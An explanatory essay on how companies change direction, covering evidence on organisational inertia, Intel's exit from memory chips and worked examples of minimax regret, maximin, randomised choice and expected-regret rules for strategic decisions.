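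Le Mens and colleagues used 440 yearly observations of 61 firms between 1987 and 1994 to compare each firm with itself at different ages. They found that a firm's speed of change, measured from its patents, fell as it grew older, steeply at first and then more gently up to about 20 years. Very few observations came from firms older than that. They call the analysis a proof of concept, because patents reveal a firm's ability to change only if it always changes as fast as it can and its patents mirror its internal structure. They did not test either condition. The firms were also young and specialised, unlike the large companies whose slowness matters most here. Still, a company can launch more products every year while changing less and less.

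One explanation is that people resist changes to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. As an organisation ages, the average time its staff have spent with each arrangement rises, even as some leave and others join. The growing resistance slows change, so arrangements last even longer. High staff turnover limits this effect, which suggests that a company with many long-serving employees should allow extra time for a change of direction.

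### Evidence that changing direction is less dangerous

Kelly and Amburgey tested Hannan and Freeman's predictions on 136 US airlines between 1962 and 1985. They recorded a change of strategy when an airline switched between carrying one product, such as passengers, and several, or when it entered or left other businesses. The industry had a large shock on 24 October 1978, when the government stopped controlling which airlines could enter and what they could charge.

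None of the changes made an airline significantly more likely to fail. Older airlines were less likely to make two of the four kinds of change, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted, but size had only a weak effect. After deregulation, airlines became less likely to move into or out of other businesses, perhaps because there was now more to gain from flying.

The airlines also tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before, and a change of one kind generally made other kinds less likely. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that an organisation gets used to a particular kind of change without becoming more flexible in general. A company that has bought ten competitors may be practised at acquisitions but not know how to replace its own technology.

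Kelly and Amburgey's test could have missed a moderate rise in the risk of failure, because it rested on 62 failures and most airlines made few changes or none. They also had to leave out 42 airlines for lack of data on size, and their measures did not capture some of the biggest moves of the period, such as the switch from linear routes to hubs.

Earlier studies gave mixed results. Two of the four core changes studied among voluntary organisations were associated with a higher risk of failure, as were three of eight among California savings and loan associations. Hannan and colleagues object that such studies usually record one change and the time since it happened, but not when the reorganisation ended, so they may mix the dangerous period with the recovery. The objection is reasonable, but it also means the cascade model has not yet been properly tested. On this evidence, a board has no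 good reason to treat every change of direction as a threat to survival, and it should estimate the danger from its own cash, contracts and competitors.

McKinsey Quarterly reports that over spans of less than three years, companies that moved more capital gave shareholders lower returns than steadier companies did. Investors may be wary of large shifts until they see results. A company that asked which choice it would regret in two years would therefore tend to decide against moving capital. Five years is longer than the period in which McKinsey found this disadvantage, but it measured the large gains from moving more capital over 15 years, and the article has no separate figure for five. A move that will eventually be profitable may look mediocre after five years, particularly if managers forget to count the value of what they have built by then.

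However, boards sometimes punish caution. Chief executives who moved less capital than their peers in their first three years were significantly more likely to lose their jobs in the next three.

### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel's early success came from a type of memory chip called DRAM. Burgelman (1991) writes in the Stanford business-school case *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that Intel had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company". In a passage that Commoncog reprints, Andy Grove, then Intel's president, later recalled that even ten years into the business, Intel stood for memories and memories usually meant Intel. Intel also made microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, but its managers regarded them as a sideline for minor uses and did not count personal computers among those uses.

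According to Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006), Intel's production managers met every month to divide factory capacity among products by a rule based on expected sales and gross margin (selling price minus the cost of making the product). The sales and finance departments supplied the figures. The rule did not depend on which product the company considered its core.

Japanese manufacturers then took the lead in memory. Rumelt explains in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that they had more automated plants and controlled their processes more tightly, so they made fewer defective chips and had lower costs. As memory became less profitable, the monthly rule gave more of Intel's capacity to microprocessors, although no senior manager had decided to leave memory.

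Burgelman's business school (Stanford GSB, 1996) describes an article he wrote with Grove, in which the first hints of trouble came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had derided them. Burgelman and Grove observe that such warnings usually come from middle managers or sales staff, who spend more time outside the company and are less affected by its beliefs.

*Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) describes how Intel's top management was still debating at the end of 1984 whether to leave the memory business. Memory by then brought in only 4% of Intel's sales, according to the consultancy Innosight, but still took a third of research spending. Lower-level managers had in effect already left the business, but the research budget did not follow the monthly rule and still reflected Intel's past business. Managers had some reason to keep funding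 memory research, since they saw memory as the product on which Intel perfected its manufacturing, but they also had a decade of commitment to defend.

In mid-1985, Grove asked Intel's chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that he would get the company out of memories, and Grove asked why they should not do it themselves. FAB's *From memory to microprocessors*, an unsigned web history, is one of many sources for this story. The question works against escalation of commitment in the same way as Staw's experiment, by giving the decision to someone who did not make the earlier one. Intel told its staff about the exit on 10 October 1985, according to The Chip Letter's *Intel's Transformation 2.0*. According to FAB, the company lost $173 million, closed eight plants and cut 7,200 jobs around that time.

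The production rule helped Intel because the better direction already had good margins. If microprocessors had still been losing money, the same rule would have given them little production capacity. A company considering a new technology that will not earn much for several years cannot rely on such a rule to shift it in time. Rumelt adds that leaving memory was easier because microprocessors were profitable and growing. Many companies have to leave their old business before the new one can support them.

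### Estimating a company's own lag

A company can learn a lot about its lag from its own records, starting with those of its last large change of direction. Managers can look up when someone first warned in writing that the old course was failing, when top management made its decision, and when most of the money and people had moved. They should trace factories, research and sales separately because these can shift at different times. At Intel, the factories had largely shifted before the decision, but research spending had not.

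The current pace of spending gives a second estimate. If the share of capital going to a new technology has grown by two percentage points a year and the plan needs it to grow by 40 points, the plan will take 20 years at that pace. Large mismatches between sales and research spending are also informative. A business with a small share of sales and a large share of the research budget is sometimes a deliberate bet on a young product, but if the product is old and its sales are shrinking, the budget is more likely to be years behind the market.

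Signed commitments set a minimum time for changing direction. Managers can add up how much of the next five years' capital spending, purchases and leases the company has already promised, and check when the longest important contract ends. Paying to leave a contract early shortens the delay but adds to the cost of reversal. Ford's recent large charge on its electric-vehicle business shows how high that cost can be.

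Managers can allow for cascades when estimating how long a change will take by asking each unit which of its own arrangements would have to change, how long that would take and which other units would then be affected. Adjustments that can happen at the same time take as long as the slowest one, but when one must wait for another, their times add up. The estimate is likely to be too short because people will miss some of the connections.

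Finally, managers should check whether the company has ever made this kind of change. If it has only grown by adding products to its existing technology, its record of fast product launches is a poor guide to how quickly it could replace that technology. For the invented company, the time it took to close its last factory and retrain the workers would be a better guide.

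## Building a regret table and choosing from it

The managers of the invented company now have a list of directions, a date from which to look back and an estimate of how long a change would take. To apply minimax regret, they also need a number for every combination of direction and state. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write each direction as a row. One way to find good candidates is to ask which direction would be best if a particular future were certain. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers took climate policies that were each the best possible in one state of the world, then calculated how far each fell short across 100 states.

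2. Write each state as a column. A state has to be something the company does not choose. "The government bans the old technology" is a state, but "our launch goes badly" is partly the company's own doing.

3. Fill in every payoff at the horizon, in the same unit. Managers can leave out any cost that is the same for all directions in a given state, because it cancels in step 5. Anderson and Zachary count this as an advantage, since such costs are often hard to estimate. Someone planning power stations, for example, does not have to work out what a national hydrogen network would cost.

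4. Find the best payoff in each column.

5. Subtract every payoff in the column from that best payoff. The results are the regrets.

6. Mark the largest regret in each row, and choose the row where it is smallest.

The usual mistake is to compare a payoff with the best in its own row. A quick check is that every column of regrets must contain at least one zero. With R(d, s) for the regret of direction d in state s, as before, the whole rule is:

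choose the direction d with the smallest value of [largest R(d, s) over all states s]

The invented company considers two states, one in which the new technology wins and one in which the old one holds its place. Its directions are Stay (keep the old technology), Turn (move to the new one) and Hedge (split the money between the two). The managers estimate the payoffs in millions of dollars.

| Direction | Payoff if new wins | Payoff if old holds | Regret if new wins | Regret if old holds | Largest regret |
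|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 30 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Turn | 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hedge | 65 | 28 | 35 | 32 | 35 |

If the new technology wins, the best payoff is Turn's 100, so the regret is 100 − 30 = 70 for Stay and 100 − 65 = 35 for Hedge. If the old one holds, the best payoff is Stay's 60, and the regret is 40 for Turn and 32 for Hedge. The largest regret is therefore 70 for Stay, 40 for Turn and 35 for Hedge, which makes Hedge the minimax-regret choice.

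### Why maximin picks a different direction

Wald's maximin rule picks the direction whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 30 for Stay, 20 for Turn and 28 for Hedge, so it picks Stay. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases.

Stay earns its 30 when the new technology wins, whereas Turn would have earned 100. Maximin ignores that 100 because it compares only the lowest payoff of each direction. Minimax regret compares how far each direction's payoff can fall below the best payoff available in the same scenario.

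Maximin and minimax regret differ most clearly when one state is a disaster whichever direction the company chooses. Suppose the managers add a third state, a deep slump in which the company loses 50 whatever it does. Every direction now has the same worst payoff, so maximin no longer favours Stay. If Turn would lose only 49, perhaps because the new plant is slightly cheaper to close, maximin selects Turn because of a difference of 1 in one state. The regrets in the slump are then 1 for Stay, 0 for Turn and 1 for Hedge, so the largest regrets remain 70, 40 and 35, and minimax regret still selects Hedge.

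Anderson and Zachary think it makes little sense to let a tiny improvement in one scenario determine the choice. They also compared the rules on randomly generated problems with two equally likely scenarios, three possible decisions and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing the decision with the lowest worst cost and 0.329 with minimax regret, compared with 0.5 for picking at random. Minimax regret's advantage is small, and real payoffs are not random numbers, so this is only mild support for using it.

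Maximin is easier to justify when the company could not survive a payoff below some level. If lenders would close the company at any payoff under 25, Turn's 20 means bankruptcy. But the managers can account for this by including the full loss from bankruptcy in the table. If that makes Turn's payoff −40, its regret when the old technology holds rises to 100, and the company would avoid Turn under minimax regret too.

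Both rules give every listed state full weight, even far-fetched ones. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose giving each state a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so managers can lower one number without raising another.

Suppose the managers give the old technology's survival a weight of 1 and the new technology's victory only 0.1. If they multiply the payoffs by these weights, the lowest are 3 for Stay, 10 for Turn and 6.5 for Hedge. Maximin then picks Turn, which does well only in the state they hardly believe in. If they multiply the regrets instead, the largest are 7 for Stay, 40 for Turn and 32 for Hedge, and minimax regret picks Stay. Dominitz and Manski find that weighted maximin often goes wrong like this. In their analysis of weighted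 minimax regret, states with zero weight never affect the choice, and the rule never switches away from a direction because the state that favours it has become more credible.

### Two other rules without probabilities

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each choice by a weighted mix of its best and worst payoffs. If w is the weight on the best payoff, Stay scores 30 + 30w, Turn scores 20 + 80w and Hedge scores 28 + 37w. Stay scores highest when w is below 0.2, Turn scores highest when w is above 0.2, and Hedge never scores highest.

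Hurwicz's rule scores each direction using only its best and worst outcomes. With ten states, a direction that yields 100 in nine of them and nothing in the tenth scores the same as one that yields 100 in one state and nothing in the other nine. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof that four mild-looking conditions together force a chooser to ignore the outcomes in between. One condition is that merging two states should make no difference if each direction under comparison yields the same in both.

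The equal-weights rule averages each row, giving 45 for Stay, 60 for Turn and 46.5 for Hedge, so it picks Turn. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely the managers divide up the future. They might split "the old technology holds" into one state where the new technology fails technically and another where regulators block it, with the same payoffs in both. The averages then become 50, 46.7 and 40.3, and the rule picks Stay. Minimax regret does not have this problem, because repeating a column leaves each option's largest regret unchanged.

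The same six payoffs can therefore support any of the three directions. Since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), theorists have compared such rules by the conditions each one satisfies. A company should settle on a rule before anyone fills in the payoffs, so that a manager who already favours Turn can't look for the rule that recommends it.

### The pull towards compromise

Minimax regret often picks a direction that is best in no state, because a direction designed for one future tends to be far from the best in another, while a middling one is never very far from the best. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, give an example with four acts whose payoffs in two states are (1, 9), (3, 6), (2, 7) and (4, 4). Maximin picks (4, 4), and a rule based only on the best payoff picks (1, 9). Minimax regret picks (2, 7), which is never more than 2 short of the best payoff in either state.

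Anderson and Zachary give an odder example, in which a company is considering two identical factories. Building each one costs 3 if nobody needs it, and going without it costs 4 if customers do. Considered alone, each factory is worth building, because 3 is less than 4. When the two are considered together, the largest possible regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building one. Managers would therefore build both if they took the decisions separately but only one if they took them together, although neither factory affects the other.

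Compromise has a drawback in the invented company too. With Turn, the regret is either 0 or 40, and with Hedge it is either 35 or 32. Choosing Hedge lowers the company's largest possible regret from 40 to 35, but leaves it with a regret of at least 32 whatever happens. Some boards will think this a poor trade-off, and no probabilities for the two states would make Hedge the best direction on average.

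### Drawing lots between directions

The company could get a lower figure than Hedge's 35 by choosing at random between Turn and Stay. Suppose it chooses Turn with probability 7/11 (about 64%) and Stay with probability 4/11. If the new technology wins, the average regret is 4/11 × 70, or about 25.5. If the old one holds, the average regret is 7/11 × 40, also about 25.5. Any other mix of Turn and Stay would raise one of these averages.

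When each of two directions is better in some state, the general rule is to choose each with probability proportional to the other's largest regret. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the resulting regret as the product of the two largest regrets divided by their sum, here 70 × 40 / 110, or about 25.5. Without a draw, a company choosing only between Turn and Stay could not get its largest regret below 40. The draw also has a higher average payoff than Hedge in both states, 74.5 against 65 if the new technology wins and 34.5 against 28 if the old one holds.

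These are averages over many draws, but the company draws only once. It ends up with either Turn or Stay, so its actual regret will be 0, 40 or 70, not 25.5. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that a random draw made before the state is known gives no protection. Someone who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing gains nothing by tossing a coin to decide which city's temperature to bet on, because they still end up with a bet they do not understand. One way to allow for this is to score the draw by the largest regret the company could face afterwards. That is 40 with a chance of 7/11 and 70 with a chance of 4/11, or about 51 on average, which is worse than the 40 from choosing Turn outright.

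The decision theorist Howard Raiffa's classic argument for tossing a coin concerns a bet on whether a ball is green or yellow when nobody knows the mix of colours. Letting a fair coin pick the colour gives an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. In the experiment in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), a third party tossed the coin after the ball was drawn, and the experimenter placed the bet on the person's behalf. A company, however, would have to toss its coin before the market settles. It also has nobody to hold it to the result, so managers whose coin picked Stay could look at their table again, see a largest regret of 70, and change their minds.

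Chance still has uses in management. Osterloh and Frey (2019) argue in *Dealing With Randomness* that controlled random decisions can give outsiders and novel ideas influence and can work against corruption, provided that people select the candidates carefully first. Their argument fits a choice among many similar research proposals better than a choice of the company's whole direction. A board that drew lots for its main technology would probably struggle to explain the result to lenders and staff.

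### Splitting the company

Drawing lots and splitting involve the same calculation but give different protection. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* applies this kind of calculation to a planner who gives some patients one treatment and the rest another. Each patient's result counts towards the total, so the planner gets the average outcome, and no single mistake affects everyone. If the invented company could split its business as cleanly, moving 64% to the new technology, its actual regret, not just its average over draws, would be about 25.5 in either state.

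A company can rarely be split this cleanly, because half a factory usually costs more than half as much as a whole one and managers' attention is limited. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) deals with costs of this kind, which choosing one direction at random would avoid. The Hedge row already includes some of them. Halfway between Stay and Turn, the payoffs would be 65 and 40, but the managers put the second at 28 because they expect two small businesses to have higher unit costs, which a booming market would cover and a stalled one would not. A loss of 10 in each state would raise the 64/36 split's largest regret to about 35.5, slightly worse than Hedge's, and a loss of 15 would make it worse than Turn's.

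The loss is probably larger when a company puts both technologies into one product. *The hybrid trap* (Suarez, Utterback and colleagues, 2018) examines carmakers and gives examples from other industries. When Japanese companies began selling portable transistor radios, American manufacturers responded with radios that combined transistors with vacuum tubes and weighed twice as much. Kodak sold a bulky, expensive product that mixed film with digital imaging. Suarez and colleagues conclude that such products usually excel at neither technology, cost more and give the company a false sense of safety. A later study of the American car market from 2009 to 2024, summarised in HKU Business School's *Bridge or Trap*, found that established carmakers that invested in hybrids did worse in the market for electric vehicles.

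This evidence comes mostly from one column of the table, the future in which the new technology wins. Transistors and digital cameras both won, so those examples show what a firm loses by compromising in that future, but not what it saves if the old technology holds. The study of carmakers measured success with electric vehicles but not the companies' earnings from the hybrids themselves. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a hybrid lets a firm take part in a change and learn from it before making a better-informed choice, at less cost than a full move, but can look like a waste if the new technology fails.

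A company with separate product lines may come closer to a clean split. If it has ten similar lines that share little, it can move six or seven of them to the new technology. Either number gives a largest regret of 28, provided that moving one line does not affect what the others earn. A mixed product, two separate divisions and a move of seven product lines are different directions, so managers should give each its own row and payoffs. Averaging the payoffs of Stay and Turn would make most of them look better than they are.

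### What the five-year question leaves out

Managers who answer the five-year question by picturing a single future use only two of the table's six cells and never consider Hedge. If they pictured the new technology winning, they would compare a regret of 70 for Stay with 0 for Turn and choose Turn. If they pictured it stalling, they would compare 0 for Stay with 40 for Turn and choose Stay.

The question can also miss regrets that nobody would discover. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, gives an example with three actions and three states. Across the states, the first action pays 10, 10 and 2, the second pays 1, 30 and 1, and the third pays 4, 18 and 7. The largest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret picks the second action. But someone who takes the first action and receives 10 cannot tell whether that was the best available or whether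 another action would have paid 30. If people feel regret only when they know they could have done better, the first action's regret of 20 disappears and its largest remaining regret is 5, so the rule picks the first action instead.

Bonanno also reviews experiments in which people preferred options that kept them from learning how the alternative would have turned out. In one, by Richard Larrick and Terry Boles, job recruits negotiated a signing bonus. Recruits who would learn the value of their best alternative only if the negotiation failed were more likely to accept a low offer than recruits who would learn it either way.

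## Whether to put probabilities in the table

The regret table does not yet include what the managers believe about the two technologies. If nearly all of them think the new one will stall, minimax regret still leads them to Hedge, just as it would if they thought the opposite. An obvious way to include these beliefs is to give each state a probability, multiply every regret by the probability of its state and add up each row. The total is the direction's *expected regret*, and the company would choose the direction with the smallest total.

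### Why average regret changes nothing

Once the managers do this, they no longer need regret at all. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and B(s) the best payoff in that state, so that the regret of direction d is B(s) − P(d, s). Then:

expected regret of d = sum over all states of p(s) × [B(s) − P(d, s)]

= [sum of p(s) × B(s)] − [sum of p(s) × P(d, s)]

= average best payoff − expected payoff of d

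The expected best payoff is the same whichever direction the company takes, so the direction with the smallest expected regret is always the one with the largest expected payoff. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, call this result well known.

If the probability p that the new technology wins is 0.3, the expected payoffs are 51 for Stay, 44 for Turn and 39.1 for Hedge, and the expected regrets are 21, 28 and 32.9. Each option's expected payoff and expected regret add up to 72, the expected best payoff (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60), so the option with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected regret. Regret can therefore change the company's choice only if the managers look at the largest regret, or if they penalise large regrets more than in proportion to their size.

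The proof assumes that p is the same for every direction. This may not hold for a large company whose own move would help the new technology win. Suppose p is 0.3 if the company stays and 0.4 if it turns. Turn then has a higher expected payoff than Stay (52 against 51) but also a higher expected regret (24 against 21), because turning makes the state with the higher best payoff more likely. In such a case, managers should choose by expected payoff rather than expected regret.

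### The probability at which the choice flips

The expected regret is 70p for Stay, 40(1 − p) for Turn and 32 + 3p for Hedge. Stay and Turn have equal expected regret when 70p = 40(1 − p), so p = 40/110, or about 0.36. Above this *break-even probability* the company does better on average with Turn, and below it with Stay. The managers can calculate this figure from the regret table by dividing Turn's regret in its bad state by the sum of the two directions' regrets in their bad states.

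Hedge beats Stay only when p is above 0.48 and beats Turn only when p is below 0.19. No probability meets both conditions, so Hedge is never best. It comes closest at the break-even point, where Stay and Turn each have an expected regret of 25.5 and Hedge has 33.1.

Most half-measures have this problem. One that earned the average of Stay and Turn in each state (65 and 40) would tie with them at p = 0.36 and lose to one of them at every other value of p. To be best on average, a half-measure has to earn more than a blend of the two full measures, for instance because the two businesses share customers. It may also be worth choosing for what the company learns from it before choosing again. A board that still prefers Hedge after looking at probabilities should be able to name the benefit that the table leaves out.

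The break-even point also helps a board whose members cannot agree on p. If five directors put it at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, all of them should still choose Turn. Their disagreement affects the choice only when some estimates are above 0.36 and others below. Even then the stakes can be small. Turn's average lead over Stay is 110p − 40, so a director at 0.4 sees Turn ahead by 4 and a director at 0.3 sees it behind by 7. The directors should write down their estimates before anyone works out the break-even point, because a director who wants Turn and knows the threshold could simply report 0.4.

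An executive's threshold for choosing Turn may differ from the company's. At p = 0.4, Turn has the higher expected payoff, 52 against 48, but there is a 60% chance that Stay will prove the better choice. An executive who expects the board to ask only whether the chosen technology won would prefer Stay at any p below one half.

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, found that people created this kind of incentive in an experiment. Participants acting as agents chose between two lotteries for someone else, the principal. One lottery was clearly better overall, but in some pairs the worse one paid more in two states out of three. The principals saw the choice and the outcome, then decided whether to pay a fixed bonus. When choosing for themselves, the principals mostly took the better lottery. But they tended to give bonuses to agents whose lottery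 had paid more than the other one, so many were more likely to reward the worse choice. Most agents foresaw this and chose the better lottery anyway. Only the more strategically minded agents tended to choose the worse one, and only after Loewenfeld had prompted them to think about what the principals would do. Senior executives are probably more like these agents than like the average participant.

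### Penalising large regrets

David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed *regret theory* in 1982. The theory treats the regret a person feels as part of what a choice is worth. Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that someone who gives up money to avoid regret will make choices that look like mistakes to anyone who counts only the money. He thought including regret might improve both predictions about decision makers and advice to them.

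Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, write the theory as a comparison of two options. If payoffs stand for how much the person values them, the person prefers x to y when

sum over all states of p(s) × Q(x(s) − y(s)) is greater than zero

The function Q gives each difference in payoff a weight in the decision, with equal and opposite weights for a gain and a shortfall of the same size. If Q is a straight line, the person maximises expected payoff. If it curves upward, a difference of 70 counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 35, and the person is *regret-averse*. A regret-averse board would be wary of Stay because it could lead to a regret of 70.

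Squaring each regret before averaging is a simple stand-in for this kind of penalty, though it is not the theory's own formula. At p = 0.3, the expected squared regret is 0.3 × 70² = 1470 for Stay, 0.7 × 40² = 1120 for Turn, and 0.3 × 35² + 0.7 × 32², or about 1084, for Hedge. Hedge now ranks first, although it had the lowest expected payoff of the three. Choosing it over Stay would lower the company's expected payoff by 11.9 but remove a 30% chance of a regret of 70.

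Under squared regret, Hedge wins only when p is between about 0.22 and 0.32. Stay wins below that range and Turn wins above it. The result also depends on the power used. If the managers raise each regret to the power 1.5 instead of squaring it, Stay remains narrowly ahead at p = 0.3, and as they raise the power further, the answer approaches that of minimax regret. Nobody on a board can say which power is correct, so the board ends up arguing about the penalty instead of p.

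The stand-in also measures each direction against the best of all three, whereas Baillon and colleagues' formula compares two at a time. With squared differences and p = 0.3 in that formula, Turn beats both Stay and Hedge, and Stay beats Hedge. The case for Hedge therefore depends partly on how one measures regret. Under both versions, a strong dislike of large regrets moves the company from Stay to Turn when those are the only two choices.

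### What experiments found about regret theory

Regret theory became influential because it could explain several well-known puzzles, such as why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. However, most direct tests have contradicted its central assumption.

*Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2025) introduces a test that isolates this assumption. Two lotteries each pay 100, 50 or 0 with equal chances, and the same draw settles both. When the first pays 100 the second pays 0, when the first pays 50 the second pays 100, and when the first pays 0 the second pays 50. Someone who cares only about prizes and their chances has no reason to prefer either. A regret-averse person should take the first, because it risks two regrets of 50 while the second risks one of 100.

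Most people in the experiments did not care how one lottery's payoffs lined up with the other's, and those who did tended to choose against regret theory's prediction. In the version of the study in Loewenfeld's thesis, about 17% of participants consistently preferred the lottery that came out ahead more often, and virtually none showed the pattern the theory predicts.

Some earlier experiments seemed to show that people give large differences extra weight. In *Salience or event splitting*, Zheng and Loewenfeld examined several that tested salience theory, a rival account that makes the same prediction for a different reason. When these experiments changed how the payoffs lined up, they also changed how many separate states participants saw, and people tend to give an outcome more weight when it is split into several lines. After controlling for this, Zheng and Loewenfeld found no consistent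 effect. A board may likewise give one technology's victory more weight if it takes up four columns of the regret table and the other's takes up one.

Baillon and colleagues tested the prediction that regret-averse people will sometimes choose in circles. Suppose that in three equally likely states option A pays 4, 4 and 2, option B pays 2, 5 and 3, and option C pays 3, 3 and 4. Each option averages 3⅓. But A beats B by 2 in one state and loses by 1 in the other two, B beats C in the same way, and C beats A. A regret-averse person should therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers first measured how much 54 students in Rotterdam valued different sums of money, then built the options separately for each student so that any regret aversion would show. They saw only a few such circles.

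Baillon and colleagues found that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory predicted the students' choices better. It explains choices by how people weigh the outcomes within each option, rather than by comparing options state by state. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, found mixed evidence for regret theory. Regret aversion was common, but it did not lead to the attitudes to risk that the theory predicts. Anderson and Zachary describe the evidence as debated and refer readers to a 2015 review by Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker, which argues for regret theory's historical importance.

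These experiments used small sums of money and private choices, so they reveal little about executives who expect shareholders to compare them with a competitor for years. But they weaken one common argument for penalising large regrets, that the penalty reflects how people already choose. A board that wants such a penalty has to defend it as a policy and accept a lower expected payoff.

### Using a range of probabilities

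The managers can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one or none at all. Under *minimax expected regret*, they find each direction's largest expected regret across the probabilities they consider reasonable, then choose the direction for which it is smallest. With two states they need to check only the ends of the range, because expected regret changes in a straight line as p changes.

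Suppose the managers' sceptical forecaster puts p at 0.2 and their optimistic one puts it at 0.5.

| Direction | Expected regret at p = 0.2 | Expected regret at p = 0.5 | Larger of the two | Larger, with the optimistic forecast at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 14 | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Turn | 32 | 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Hedge | 32.6 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 32.6 |

The company would choose Turn, whose expected regret is never above 32. If the managers shrink the range to a single probability, the rule becomes maximising expected payoff. If they widen it to run from 0 to 1, the rule becomes minimax regret, which chooses Hedge. In this example, with a range that reaches up to 1, the company chooses Hedge only if the range also reaches below 0.125. Managers who choose Hedge on grounds of regret are therefore treating it as a serious possibility that the new technology has less than one chance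 in eight.

Savage's group rule measures how far each direction falls short of the one each member thinks best, and it gives a different answer from the same two forecasts. Stay falls short of Turn by 15 on the optimist's odds, and Turn falls short of Stay by 18 on the sceptic's, so the group would choose Stay. Minimax expected regret compares the company with someone who knows the future, whereas Savage's rule compares it with someone who knows only the odds. Savage's rule seems better suited to settling a dispute between directors, since neither of them expects perfect foresight.

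It is hard to justify a range of probabilities that includes 0.2 but excludes 0.19. Halpern and Leung instead give each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1 for how credible it is, with the most credible at 1. The managers multiply each expected regret by the weight of the distribution it came from, then compare each option's largest result as before. If they trust the optimistic forecaster half as much as the sceptic, Stay's expected regret at p = 0.5 falls from 35 to 17.5. This is Stay's largest weighted regret and is well below Turn's 32, so the company would stay. Any weight below about 0.91 on the optimistic forecast switches the choice to Stay, so the earlier preference for Turn was weak.

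Halpern and Leung also give a way to change the weights as evidence arrives, which they illustrate with a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The robot has fallen down stairs that were either ten feet high, breaking one cupcake, or fifteen feet high, breaking ten. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Carrying on has a regret of 0 if one broke and 10,000 if ten did, and going back for new cupcakes has the reverse. Stopping to check has a regret of 4,999 in both cases. With equal weights, the robot should check.

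Then a passer-by reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. The chance of this was 90% if one cake broke and about 35% if ten did. The weight on the ten-cake hypothesis therefore drops to 0.35/0.9, or about 0.39, and the largest weighted regret of carrying on falls to about 3,900. The robot should now carry on. Without weights, even a report that the first 990 cakes were intact would not have changed its choice, because each hypothesis still fixes the number of broken cakes.

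A company could treat its forecasters in the same way, lowering the weight of anyone who had thought the latest sales figures unlikely. But Halpern and Leung warn that this works only if the process behind the observations stays the same. If a government withdraws its subsidy for the new technology, a forecaster's good record from before the change is weaker evidence. Stoye (2012) observes in *New Perspectives on Statistical Decisions Under Ambiguity*, a review of minimax methods in statistics, that some uncertainty remains however much data people collect. The managers should therefore not expect their range of probabilities to narrow to a single number before they have to choose.

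### Knowledge against invented precision

The main argument for including probabilities is that leaving them out wastes what people know. Savage's bet on the future of the car engine showed how silly the result can be. A company that has spent ten years selling to the customers in question knows something about them. Choosing between Stay and Turn also commits the managers to a view of p, even if they don't state it. If they care about average payoff and choose Stay, they are acting as if p were below 0.36, and saying so lets a colleague object.

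Halpern and Leung make the opposing case with the cupcakes. Having no idea which hypothesis is true is different from believing that both are equally likely, but a single probability cannot express the difference. If the robot treats the two heights as equally likely, it should check the cakes. If it puts 0.51 on the lower stairs it should carry on, and if it puts 0.51 on the higher ones it should go back. Nobody can defend the difference between 0.50 and 0.51, but at 0.51 on the lower stairs, carrying on beats checking by only 99, on payoffs of up to 10,000. Changing course over such a small difference loses little if the probability is roughly right. The greater danger is a figure that looks precise but is badly wrong. If the managers stay because they put p at 0.35 when 0.6 was nearer the truth, they give up 26 on average.

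The other worry is that whoever estimates the probabilities may be biased. Anderson and Zachary explain that public planners like minimax regret partly because their decisions can make or cost individual firms a lot of money, and a fixed procedure without probabilities protects the planners from suspicion of favouritism. Inside a company, the head of the new-technology division is often both the person best placed to estimate p and the one with most to gain from a high figure.

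Leaving out probabilities does not remove that temptation, because the payoffs are estimates too. If the managers lower Turn's payoff from 100 to 80 in the scenario where the new technology wins, the break-even probability rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Anderson and Zachary add that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. A manager who can't influence p can therefore still argue for adding a scenario to the table.

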